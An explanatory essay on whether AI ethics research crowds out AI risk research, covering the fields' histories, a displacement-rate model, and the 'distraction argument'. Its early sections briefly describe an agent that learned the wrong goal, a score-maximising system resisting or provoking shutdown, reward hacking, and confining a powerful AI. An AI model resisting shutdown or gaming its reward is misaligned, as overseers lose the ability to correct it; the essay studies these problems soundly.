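# Whether research attention to AI ethics crowds out work on AI risk

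## AI ethics, AI risk research and the meaning of crowding out

Two research fields study the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) can do. AI ethics research concerns harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is accountable, mostly from systems already in use. AI risk research concerns severe harm from misalignment (systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend), serious misuse and loss of human control. It has technical and governance sides. Many authors call the technical side AI safety, and some use that term for the whole field.

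*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes a continuing struggle between AI ethics and AI risk research over scarce resources such as attention and funding. Whether growth in AI ethics research has reduced AI risk research is a causal question, and it is harder to state properly than it looks.

### What the two fields study

Questions in AI ethics are usually about systems that people already use. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites well-known studies which found that a face-analysis program made more mistakes on some groups of people than on others, and that an algorithm in a health system referred too few Black patients for care. Other questions are about remedies, such as what recourse a person should have after an automated system turns them down. Some of the work is mathematical. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*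 (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes individual fairness, under which similar people get similar treatment, from group fairness, under which groups have equal acceptance rates or equal error rates. Some of these criteria cannot be met at the same time, so a designer has to make a partly moral choice among them.

Risk researchers more often ask about behaviour that could become dangerous as systems grow more capable. In one experiment described in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. How to notice or prevent this in more powerful systems is an open problem.

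A second problem concerns the off switch. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) describes the problem for a system that picks whatever action scores highest. Such a system has a reason to resist shutdown if shutdown scores too low, and a reason to provoke its overseers into pressing the button if it scores too high. If the score is set so that the system is indifferent to shutdown, the system gains by taking large gambles and forcing a shutdown whenever they go badly. Misuse raises more practical questions, such as how a developer can tell, before releasing a model, whether it would help a novice make a biological weapon.

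Writers often distinguish the fields as "near-term" and "long-term". In his June 2024 essay *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström proposed dropping those words, because many experts by then thought the decisive advances might come within the decade. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) add that bias and inequality are not only near-term problems, since they will be around for the foreseeable future. They dislike the names "ethics" and "safety" too, because protecting future people is an ethical aim and a biased policing tool is a safety matter for the people it wrongs. Authors draw the border between the fields in different places, and some change it over time. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but Bengio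 and colleagues left them out of the 2026 edition.

### Where each field came from

Worry about bias in computer systems is older than the current wave of machine learning. According to Dean and colleagues, data-mining researchers took it up in the 2000s, and it gained force when the news organisation ProPublica investigated racial inequality in software used for pretrial detention and legal scholars argued that such systems could violate anti-discrimination law. A workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency at a large machine-learning conference grew into a separate conference, FAccT. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) calls it the flagship venue for this research. The field draws on law, the social sciences and philosophy as well as computer science. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane and colleagues, 2022) uses "AI ethics" as an umbrella term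 for work on fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability, bias, equity and justice.

Risk research began as speculation. Burden and colleagues trace it to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to build a safe advanced AI and only later to solve the safety problems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and collected the arguments of that period in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Most of this work was theoretical. Experiments became common after neural networks began to succeed at scale in the 2010s, and social scientists joined to work on governance. Roytburg and Miller (2025),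 in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning philosophical worries into a technical agenda. One of the paper's five problems is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the task its designers intended.

These histories left the fields with different publishing habits. AI ethics has two dedicated conferences, FAccT and AIES. Risk research has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note, and much of its newest work comes out as preprints and blog posts. A count of conference papers therefore covers ethics research more fully than risk research.

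### Work that both fields claim

Large neural networks are opaque, and their developers cannot simply look inside one to see why it produced a given output. Ethics researchers want explanations that people subject to a decision can understand and act on. Risk researchers want to inspect a model's internals for signs of dangerous behaviour, which they call interpretability. Roytburg and Miller treat both as a shared concern with opacity. They similarly pair accountability, an ethics concern, with scalable oversight, a risk concern about how to keep reliable human supervision over complex systems.

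Ethics and safety researchers can even use the same tools. Autoencoders, for example, are neural networks that learn compact representations of data. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that ethics researchers use them to study bias in what a model has learned, while safety researchers use them to pick out concepts that people can recognise. Both fields also study how to elicit human values and get a system to respect them.

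The overlap between AI ethics and AI risk research complicates claims that they compete. A paper on interpretability may count as ethics research, risk research or both. Ethics work could also lead to more risk work, for example if an ethics grant funded a method that made a later risk paper easier to write.

### What could be crowded out

Papers are the most visible candidate. Another is guidance documents, meaning the principles, recommendations, standards and rules for AI that companies, governments and other bodies publish. The researchers and money behind both are also candidates, as is the attention of the public and politicians.

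Whether AI ethics crowds out work on AI risk may depend on which resource they compete for, because resources are scarce in different ways. A researcher has limited working hours, and a minister who spends the week on one AI bill can't spend it on another. However, a conference can accept more papers when more good ones arrive, and a guidance document can add a chapter on catastrophic misuse without cutting the one on privacy.

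If a foundation moves a million dollars from risk grants to ethics grants, its funding for risk research falls by that amount. But the number of risk researchers and the number of risk papers may not change if an AI company hires the researchers who lost their grants. Risk research can also lose talent even if its funding holds steady, because students who would have worked on misalignment choose fairness and the grants go to weaker applicants. A shift in funding this year might not show in publications for another two or three years.

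### Measuring displacement

Crowding out, or displacement, happens when growth in one kind of work leaves less of another kind than there would otherwise have been. Nobody can observe how much there would otherwise have been. A field's growth or decline doesn't show whether displacement occurred, because a growing field might have grown faster and a shrinking field might have shrunk just as much anyway.

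People often use "crowding out" more loosely. Laufer and colleagues wrote that an outsized focus on machine learning and on quantitative fairness work at FAccT was displacing discussion of AI policy and governance. Their evidence was the mix of topics in the conference's papers, which is good evidence that policy papers were few but doesn't show whether fewer fairness papers would have led to more of them. The additional policy papers might have gone to law journals or never been written.

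A displacement rate makes the comparison explicit. Let ΔE be the extra ethics work and ΔR the change in risk work that it causes. Then

d = −ΔR/ΔE

and, with papers as the unit, d is the number of risk papers lost for each extra ethics paper.

In an invented example, researchers publish 100 ethics papers and 40 risk papers in one year. A funder then opens a new ethics programme, and the next year researchers publish 120 ethics papers and 60 risk papers. If they would still have published 100 ethics papers without the programme, ΔE is 20. The rate then depends on how many risk papers they would have published without the programme.

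| Risk papers without the programme | Risk papers with it | ΔR | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | −20 | 1 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 60 | +10 | −0.5 |

In the top row, each extra ethics paper displaced one risk paper. In the middle row, ethics papers displaced no risk papers. In the bottom row, every two extra ethics papers led to one additional risk paper. Both fields grew by 20 papers in all three rows, so we can't tell from the published record alone which row is true.

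Values of d between 0 and 1 mean partial displacement. The rate can exceed 1 if an ethics paper uses up resources that could have produced several risk papers. How much risk work an extra ethics paper displaces is a separate quantity from how much ethics work an extra risk paper displaces. The two have different causes and may differ in size.

ΔR includes only changes that the ethics work caused. A new chatbot that catches the public's interest may draw people into both fields, and both would then grow even if each were taking recruits from the other.

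### Fixed and growing pools

The size of d depends largely on where the extra resources come from, and Häggström offers a simple model of this. His essay later appeared as a chapter in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He says that most of his own contributions are on the safety side.

Häggström models crowding out with two neighbouring fields, A and B, whose union, C, is all systematic thinking about the consequences of AI and how to make them good. If C has a fixed pool of attention and resources, B must lose whatever A gains. But interest in A may persuade people that C as a whole matters, and so enlarge the pool. Some of the new resources then go to B, and if enough do, B gains overall. Häggström considers it far from obvious which effect is larger, and calls this an empirical question. He used safety as A because he was examining the complaint that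 AI safety harms AI ethics, but the model works equally well with ethics as A and risk research as B.

Either result can follow from the same rise in interest in ethics. Suppose C has $100 million a year, with $60 million for ethics and $40 million for risk research, and the rise in interest gives ethics another $10 million. If the pool is fixed, risk research drops to $30 million and d is 1. If the rise in interest expands the pool to $114 million, ethics has $70 million and risk research has $44 million, a gain of $4 million for risk research, so d is −0.4.

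The cases in between follow from a little algebra. As long as no dollar counts for both fields, the change in B is the change in C minus the change in A, so

d = −ΔB/ΔA = 1 − ΔC/ΔA.

Risk research can therefore lose funding even when the pool grows. If the pool grows by $6 million while ethics gains $10 million, risk research loses $4 million and d is 0.4. Risk research avoids a loss only if the pool grows by at least as much as ethics funding does. The pool could also shrink, for instance if donors tired of the whole subject, and then d would exceed 1.

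This arithmetic is less strict when the fields share work. Ten new interpretability papers that belong to both add ten to A and ten to B, but only ten to C. The model also doesn't specify where new money for C comes from. It may come from AI research unrelated to harm, or from outside AI, without taking money from risk research. The pool is also probably less fixed over longer periods. The number of trained researchers is fixed this year, but universities can train many more over ten years.

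### Raw counts and shares

Most of the available evidence consists of counts, reported either raw or as a share. The raw count is the number of papers in a field, and the share is that number divided by all papers in the corpus, the set of documents under study. A field's raw count can rise while its share falls, because AI research as a whole has grown so fast. The ten conferences that Silva and Oduro examined accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025. A field with 100 of those papers in 2020 and 200 in 2025 would have doubled its output, but its share would have fallen from 1.4% to 1.0%. It would have needed about 290 papers in 2025 to keep its 2020 share.

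Shares are more misleading when the total contains only the two fields being compared. The two shares must add up to 100%, so when one rises the other falls, regardless of how much work each field did. In the example with the growing pool, funding for risk research rose from $40 million to $44 million, but its share fell from 40% to under 39%. Anyone who looked only at the share would wrongly report that risk research had been displaced.

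If the worry is that too few people are working on misalignment, the raw count is the more relevant measure, because a proof or an experiment is worth no less when someone else publishes a paper on fairness. The share is the better measure for a newspaper's front page or a parliamentary session, where space or time is limited.

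## The view that attention to ethics takes effort from AI risk

### Yampolskiy's case against machine ethics

In 2011 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, presented a paper that called machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that can make their own moral decisions, "a wrong approach". The subject had grown quickly over the previous decade, but in the published version, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013), Yampolskiy wrote that the "perceived abundance" of research on machine safety was misleading. He considered most of the papers purely philosophical, with little in them beyond debate over whether to give machines a Kantian, utilitarian or religious moral code.

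Yampolskiy doubted that any such code could work. He argued that ethical norms differ between people, so no single choice would satisfy humanity as a whole, and that a machine that behaved only as morally as humans do would sometimes act immorally. Above all, he did not want machines to pass moral judgment on people, because people who gave them that power could not take it back. He later used military drones as an example in *Roman Yampolskiy on AI Safety Engineering*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute). He contrasted a drone that decides for itself which humans to kill with one that finds possible targets and waits for a person to decide.

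Yampolskiy's alternative, AI safety engineering, treats an AI system as a product that must meet a specification. One method is to confine a powerful AI and let it answer only "safe questions", which a human could answer without its help. For example, a scientist might have two possible cures for cancer, each of which takes three years to test, and no idea which to try first. The AI could pick one. If it picked the wrong one, the cure would come three years later, as it might have if the scientist had chosen alone. Yampolskiy also set the field the grand challenge of building a system that can redesign itself and prove to outsiders that each new version is still safe.

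Machine ethics tries to make machines into moral agents, whereas AI ethics now usually means work such as checking whether a bank's lending program treats women fairly. Machine ethics is in some ways closer to risk research. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) list Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI", a proposal to give very powerful machines values that favour humans, as a variant of machine ethics. They complain that the rapid growth of this whole literature "has not brought real progress", and that machine ethicists discuss only machines of roughly human intelligence or below. A machine far more powerful than humans could ignore the punishments and rewards that keep humans in line.

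Luke Muehlhauser, who conducted the MIRI interview, and Yampolskiy both wanted more risk research but disagreed about how to do it. Muehlhauser told Yampolskiy that he saw the two approaches as complementary. He said engineering constraints might be enough for limited systems, but a fully autonomous machine would have to want the same things that people want. Yampolskiy replied that fully autonomous machines can never be safe and that nobody should build them.

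The 2013 paper also contains little about crowding out. Yampolskiy asked for engineering to supplement the philosophy. He was glad that *Science* and other prestigious journals had published articles on robot ethics and machine ethics, because he expected growing acceptance of the topic to open mainstream venues to safety research. If he was right, ethics papers made later risk papers easier to publish, and the displacement rate was negative. His remark about perceived abundance gives some support to the crowding-out view, since people who count philosophical papers as safety research may conclude that enough people already work on the problem.

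### Later complaints

More recent critics do have today's AI ethics in mind. Bristow and colleagues collected risk researchers' complaints about ethics researchers, but warned that the two camps they describe are stereotypes. One complaint is that working only on present harms may be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic, because AI capabilities are growing at an unpredictable pace and nobody has a method for ensuring that a powerful system's goals are compatible with human ones. If people lose control of such a system, it will matter little that an earlier one granted loans fairly. Risk researchers also complain about conduct. They say that their critics dismiss language models as "spicy autocorrect" without considering that such models could become autonomous agents, and that people have suffered socially and professionally for raising concerns about catastrophe in good faith.

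In 2023 remarks to *Rolling Stone* that Häggström quotes, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that machines much smarter than humans, which might replace us as "the apex intelligence", were a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. He added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström accuses Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two prominent critics of AI risk research, of leaving out that last part, which shows that Hinton was asking for urgent work on both problems, when they quoted him.

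Yudkowsky came much closer to alleging crowding out. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, quotes his guess that people who work on AI bias were broadening every term for work against extinction "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". Yudkowsky gave no example of a project that had lost support this way. Albergotti makes the more modest argument that any one organisation would probably struggle to handle every effect of AI. He asks readers to imagine that the US workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions.

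The history of the term "AI safety" doesn't fit Yudkowsky's guess very well. In the blog post *Alignment and Safety Part One: What Is AI Safety?*, a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute recalls that people worried about extinction adopted the term around 2015 to make their work look more legitimate by grouping it with problems such as self-driving car crashes. Some of them later promoted the narrower term "existential safety" to undo the dilution. So at least part of the broadening was the risk researchers' own strategy, and ethics researchers need not have had any hostile plan. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, also disputes the charge, telling Albergotti that safety work had always covered a broad range of harms and that others were trying to narrow it.

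Explicit statements of the view from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, and the closest ones have other targets. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book he wrote with Yudkowsky, Soares criticises people who are worried about superintelligence but campaign on job loss, deepfakes or data centres' water use. He writes that these issues are real and overlap a little with superintelligence, but that solving them would not stop companies from building it. He has watched friends in policy work for years on problems such as chatbots that help bioterrorists, without achieving anything he thinks would prevent superintelligence. He is complaining about lost effort, but by risk advocates who chose to work on these issues, and bioterrorism is itself a severe risk. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, criticises AI policy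 organisations and think tanks for caring too much about respectability while most policymakers have never heard of extinction risk.

The forum post *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues* lists several stock replies to the argument in its title. One is that the argument is itself a distraction from possible extinction. The post also accepts that people have only so much attention to give to AI. If that is true, attention to ethics must take some attention away from AI risk, though not necessarily much.

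### Three different claims

People who complain about attention to AI ethics may mean that ethics matters less than risk, that the methods of ethics research won't solve risk problems, or that ethics work reduces the amount of risk work, which is the only one of the three claims that describes crowding out.

Hinton's ranking is about importance. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) rejects what it describes as a popular argument, that AI safety should deal only with existential risks because the stakes are highest. That argument is also about importance. Neither implies that attention to ethics has slowed work on AI risk, just as someone can think cancer is more serious than arthritis without believing that arthritis research has slowed the search for a cure.

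Yampolskiy, Soares and those who compare ethics work to rearranging deck chairs are making claims about methods. Roytburg and Miller describe a related criticism, the Scoping Argument: ethics researchers often criticise whole social systems, and engineers struggle to turn the resulting recommendations into something they can build. Even if all of this is right and ethics work is useless against misalignment, it might not take anything away from the people who study misalignment.

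Importance does affect how much any displacement would matter. Let v be the value of a risk paper measured in ethics papers. An extra ethics paper adds 1 unit of value and, at displacement rate d, removes dv units, so it does net harm if

dv > 1.

If a risk paper is worth as much as an ethics paper (v = 1), ethics papers do net harm only when each one displaces more than one risk paper. If a risk paper is worth 50 times as much (v = 50), ethics papers do net harm at any displacement rate d above 0.02. The best reason to take the view seriously is probably that someone who thinks AI could kill everyone, and that risk research could prevent it, should worry about a displacement rate too small for most studies to detect. But a high v isn't evidence that d is above zero, and the same person has just as much reason to care if d is slightly negative, which would mean that ethics papers lead to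 more risk papers.

### How ethics work could reduce risk work

For d to be positive, something must connect the two kinds of work. For example, a funder may treat "responsible AI" as a single budget line, which makes the pool fixed. Risk grants should then fall in the same year that ethics grants rise, and by about the same amount. This should happen at funders with a combined programme but not at funders with a separate one for risk.

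Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, recommend something close to a combined programme. They define AI safety as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They want safety funders to be open to projects that don't mention catastrophe, and AI companies to stop keeping separate ethics and safety teams. They respond to the worry that this would lower the priority of research on catastrophic harm by saying that such research would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it reduced harm more effectively than other work. However, they suspect that it is not more effective. If funders took their advice and shared that suspicion, some money would probably be displaced from risk research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would consider this displacement an improvement.

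Attention to ethics might also reduce risk research by drawing away new researchers, since a doctoral student usually writes only one thesis. The size of the loss depends on what the additional ethics students would have done otherwise. If ten more students choose fairness and one of them would have studied misalignment, d is 0.1 with students as the unit. The other nine might have gone into law, sociology or ordinary machine learning. If this effect exists, the losses should come mostly from students with the technical training to do either kind of work, and should show up in publications years later. Where risk programmes already turn away good applicants, the number of risk researchers might not fall.

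Time on policy agendas is scarcer, at least in the short run. If hearings on discrimination reduce work on AI risk, the effect should be immediate and should fade once the hearings end. It should also be weaker where one bill or agency can deal with both subjects.

The UK's AI Safety Institute provides a partial test of this view. When Rishi Sunak's government set it up in 2023, he said its subjects would run from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, The Independent reported. In February 2025 the next government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would not focus on bias. If work on bias had been taking up much of the institute's time, this should have freed staff for severe risks. But Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the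 institute's work "won't change", and he told the UK Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had always had. His department dealt with bias elsewhere, and his statement to Parliament mentions a "fairness innovation challenge" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A minister has reasons to say that little has changed, but if Kyle's account is accurate, the institute had never done much on bias, so its broad official remit had displaced little work on risk.

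A company that has published ethical principles and hired a small ethics team may also feel that it has done enough and see no need for a team on loss of control. This could happen even without a fixed pool of resources, since the company could afford both teams. Critics make a similar argument about ethics principles that take the place of regulation. The displacement rate could even exceed 1, since a cheap set of principles might prevent an expensive research programme. If this argument is right, companies that adopt ethics programmes should be less likely to begin risk work than similar companies that do not. The opposite is also plausible, because an ethics office may give a company's first risk researcher somewhere to work and a manager willing to listen.

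Finally, risk research could suffer from its association with ethics. Albergotti reports a worry that "AI safety" would come to mean what conservatives call "woke AI", and that work on bioweapons would lose support as a result. The former UK research director writes that this has since happened to some degree, with the Trump administration and technology interests using the association to dismiss concerns about both unemployment and extinction, though he isn't sure how well this has worked. If the association matters, risk research should lose the most support where ethics is politically unpopular, and should regain support after a change of name. Hostile politicians could cause such a loss even if ethics research had not grown, so the loss would be only partly an effect of ethics research.

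### Why few people make the accusation

Häggström expected AI ethics and AI safety researchers to accuse each other equally, but he found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He found little from the safety side beyond an occasional snide remark by Yudkowsky and comparisons like Hinton's. The safety researchers he talks to almost never express annoyance at ethicists' work, but they are annoyed when ethicists insist that talk of AI risk is harmful and should stop.

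Häggström's evidence is informal, and he belongs to the safety side. But the lists that Bristow and colleagues compiled show the same pattern. Ethics researchers' complaints about risk researchers include competition for money and talent, while risk researchers' complaints about ethics researchers do not.

Risk researchers rarely complain that ethics work takes resources from them, which is some evidence against the view. They publish a great deal about what holds their field back, and if ethics projects had been taking their grants, they would have had the information and the motive to say so. But some may keep quiet because they want ethics researchers as allies, or because complaining about too much work on discrimination would sound callous. The number of complaints is also a poor measure of displacement in either direction. If the many complaints from ethics researchers don't prove that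 risk research displaces ethics work, the scarcity of complaints from risk researchers doesn't prove that ethics work leaves risk research unaffected.

The lack of complaints is better evidence against some kinds of displacement than others. An applicant who loses a grant to an ethics project can often find out who won, so it would be surprising if this happened regularly and almost nobody mentioned it. But if attention to ethics keeps students from ever considering misalignment, or companies from thinking of hiring a risk team, the displacement could be substantial without producing any complaints, because nobody has been turned down.

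## The opposite view, that attention to AI risk takes effort from ethics

Ethics researchers often argue that talk of extinction or catastrophe draws attention and resources away from the harm AI does now. Risk researchers rarely make the reverse accusation. The ethics researchers' complaint, known as the distraction argument, spread quickly in 2023 after two public warnings. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, published a letter asking AI labs to pause their largest experiments. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* quotes the letter's question about whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Two months later, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority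 alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Brauner and Chan (2023), who had helped with the statement as volunteers, recall in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that distraction was the most common objection to it.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google researcher, gave a keynote in Berlin that June. *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized* (Meyer, 2023) reports that she saw an attempt to divert the world from bias, disinformation and mass surveillance to threats that may never arrive. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit algorithms, said the same month that a "sci-fi narrative" was distracting people from tractable problems they could start on at once. An editorial in the journal *Nature*, quoted in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In October Joy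 Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, made the claim about resources explicit, saying that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also said that speculative predictions should not crowd out "proximate challenges". Meta was a large AI developer, so his support is awkward for critics who think the industry promotes fear of extinction to escape regulation.

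### Statements from 2025 and 2026

Many recent critics say that AI companies distract the public on purpose. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares them with the cigarette makers who responded to evidence of harm in the 1950s by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives talk about future dangers instead, which makes current harms look small and makes the companies look like the only ones able to control their products. He notes that a European Commission document from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement and praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. This sequence fits his account, but ordinary lobbying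 alone could explain the last step.

The bioethicist Nancy Jecker explains the attention to AI risk without assuming that anyone planned to distract from ethics. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, she says that most people in the tech industry don't need to worry about a biased algorithm turning them down for a job or a loan. She also blames tech leaders' financial interests and journalists' desire for clicks.

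In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Timnit Gebru says that tech leaders market their products as "superintelligent" instead of discussing "faulty, unreliable systems", while lobbying to regulate themselves. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that a debate over whether AI will bring apocalypse or redemption leaves out data centres and military AI.

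Silva and Oduro, who found that safety papers had overtaken ethics papers at ten conferences, describe a more specific way for risk to displace ethics. AI companies publish frameworks that say which dangerous capabilities would trigger extra safeguards. Most cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but have no trigger for racial discrimination, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover discriminatory harm. The frameworks affect which tests researchers build, and the tests affect which research can get funded and published. If this is right, research on discrimination should lose ground mainly where it depends on the companies' tests or money, and much less in law or sociology departments.

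### The premises

Most versions of the distraction argument rely on four premises:

1. Attention and resources are finite.
2. AI ethics and AI risk draw on the same attention and resources.
3. AI risk is winning a growing part of them.
4. AI risk deserves less of them than AI ethics does.

The first three claims are about displacement, and the second is the most doubtful of them. Attention is finite, but coverage of AI risk may not displace coverage of AI ethics. A newspaper that runs a story on extinction from AI may drop a story about football and keep the one about biased hiring software.

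The third premise limits how large the loss could be. Ethics can't have lost more work than risk has gained, unless each unit of risk work displaces more than one unit of ethics work. The gain may be small among researchers. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only about 3% of the AI researchers in a survey raised existential risk, though a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future systems. Politicians and journalists could still be giving more attention to risk than to ethics.

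The fourth premise is about the size of the risk. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), Philip Ball argues that most predictions by people in the AI industry have been wrong. Whittaker told her Berlin audience that there was no evidence AI was close to malevolent superintelligence. Both claims could be true even if ethics research has never lost a grant to risk research. Price and Connelly's reply to *Nature*, that the editorial ignored the consequences of being wrong, is also about the size of the risk.

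The fourth premise determines how bad a given amount of displacement would be. If d′ is the number of ethics papers lost for each extra risk paper, and v is again the value of a risk paper in ethics papers, an extra risk paper does net harm if

d′ > v.

Two people can agree about how much ethics research is displaced by risk research and still disagree about whether it is a problem. Suppose five extra risk papers displace one ethics paper, so that d′ is 0.2. Someone who thinks a risk paper is worth a tenth of an ethics paper (v = 0.1) should object, while someone who thinks it is worth 50 ethics papers should not mind even if d′ were 1.

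### A causal account

Few people who make this argument explain how the displacement happens, but *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, does. It argues that governments pass only a certain number of laws each year, academics can't consider every risk at once, and funders have to choose priorities. The essay also addresses the objection that there is no need to choose, since the people who want to prioritise extinction also want to prioritise more immediate risks. It replies that attention is finite too, and that people take cues from each other about where to direct it, so public attention gathers on a few subjects.

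When people copy each other's concerns, a small shift of attention from AI ethics to AI risk could grow larger than anyone intended. A few scientists' warnings could lead journalists to write about extinction, and the coverage could then lead funders and ministers to ask about it. But people could also copy each other's interest in the dangers of AI generally, which would bring more attention to bias as well. The account doesn't establish which of these happens.

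BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) suggests that privacy violations and misinformation get less attention because they look trivial next to annihilation. That would explain why extinction in particular crowds out other AI harms, but Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) found no such effect in experiments on public concern.

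Richards and colleagues also give examples of rules that would help with one problem but worsen another. Limits on the open release of AI models might prevent an autonomous system from escaping human control, but they could make AI less transparent and help monopolies. This conflict would remain even if legislators had unlimited time, so it isn't a conflict over attention.

They support the fourth premise by arguing that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is very unlikely. They point out that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and they expected many chances to intervene before a fully automated economy could end that dependence. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, so this part of the essay should be reassessed, but the part about finite attention doesn't depend on how capable AI is. They object to making extinction a global priority, but they don't want risk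 research to stop.

They write that prioritising existential risk may make it harder to reduce known risks, but that "the converse is not true", which would mean that attention to ethics doesn't crowd out work on risk. Limited attention can't explain this asymmetry, since an hour that a minister spends on bias is also an hour not spent on extinction. Their better reason is that work on present problems helps with future ones. For example, tools that protect people from manipulation by today's AI might also protect them from a superintelligence. However, they accept that some risk research, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems, has immediate benefits. Each kind of work can therefore help the other, and they don't show that one helps more.

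### OpenAI's choice of words

A leading AI company's own publications are a reasonable place to check whether talk of risk displaces talk of ethics. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 180 publications that OpenAI staff wrote or co-wrote, covering December 2015 to July 2025. They counted words by computer and read the passages that used a form of "ethic", such as "ethics" or "unethical". These words appeared in 31 of the publications (17.2%) but only 16 of the web articles (3.8%). Even in those articles, their use was usually incidental. For example, the article that used them most announced the hiring of a compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber had included the word "ethics".

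Their yearly counts for the website include the following.

| Word | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Safe, safety | 16 | 121 | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 0 | 19 | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Policy | 143 | 27 | 11 | 20 | 92 | 122 | 57 |

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's articles for broad audiences "largely displace ethics discourse in favour of safety". Their counts show that OpenAI prefers the language of safety when it addresses the public. That preference matters if, as they argue, the company's words influence whose expertise is taken seriously and which risks people notice.

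But the counts don't show safety language replacing ethics language. "Ethics" was never common on the website, and it peaked in 2024, the same year as "safety". "Ethics" might have become more common if OpenAI had talked less about safety, or it might have stayed near zero. Comparing OpenAI with similar companies that talk less about safety would help show which is more likely.

Word counts are also an unreliable guide to what articles are about. "Policy" peaked in 2017 because OpenAI was writing about reinforcement learning, in which a policy is the rule an AI agent uses to choose its actions. By 2023 the word more often meant rules for using AI or proposals for governing it. An article about child safety adds to the count for "safety" even if it doesn't discuss extinction. An article can also discuss discrimination or privacy without using the word "ethics". Of 52 research articles that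 OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety", only seven used "ethics" in their text. The tag may have meant little, or the articles may have discussed ethical issues in other terms, and a word count isn't enough to tell which.

Two of the three publications that used "ethics" most often were *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which are about misuse and safety. These two papers, at least, used the vocabulary of ethics in research on risk. The counts don't measure how many people OpenAI employed on either subject or how much it spent.

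### A philosophical reply

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the distraction argument from media articles and focus more on companies and politicians. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps tech executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, leads companies to steer public discussion toward future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. These effects then distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

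Investment in generative AI rose to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Some of the money could also pay for work on present harms.
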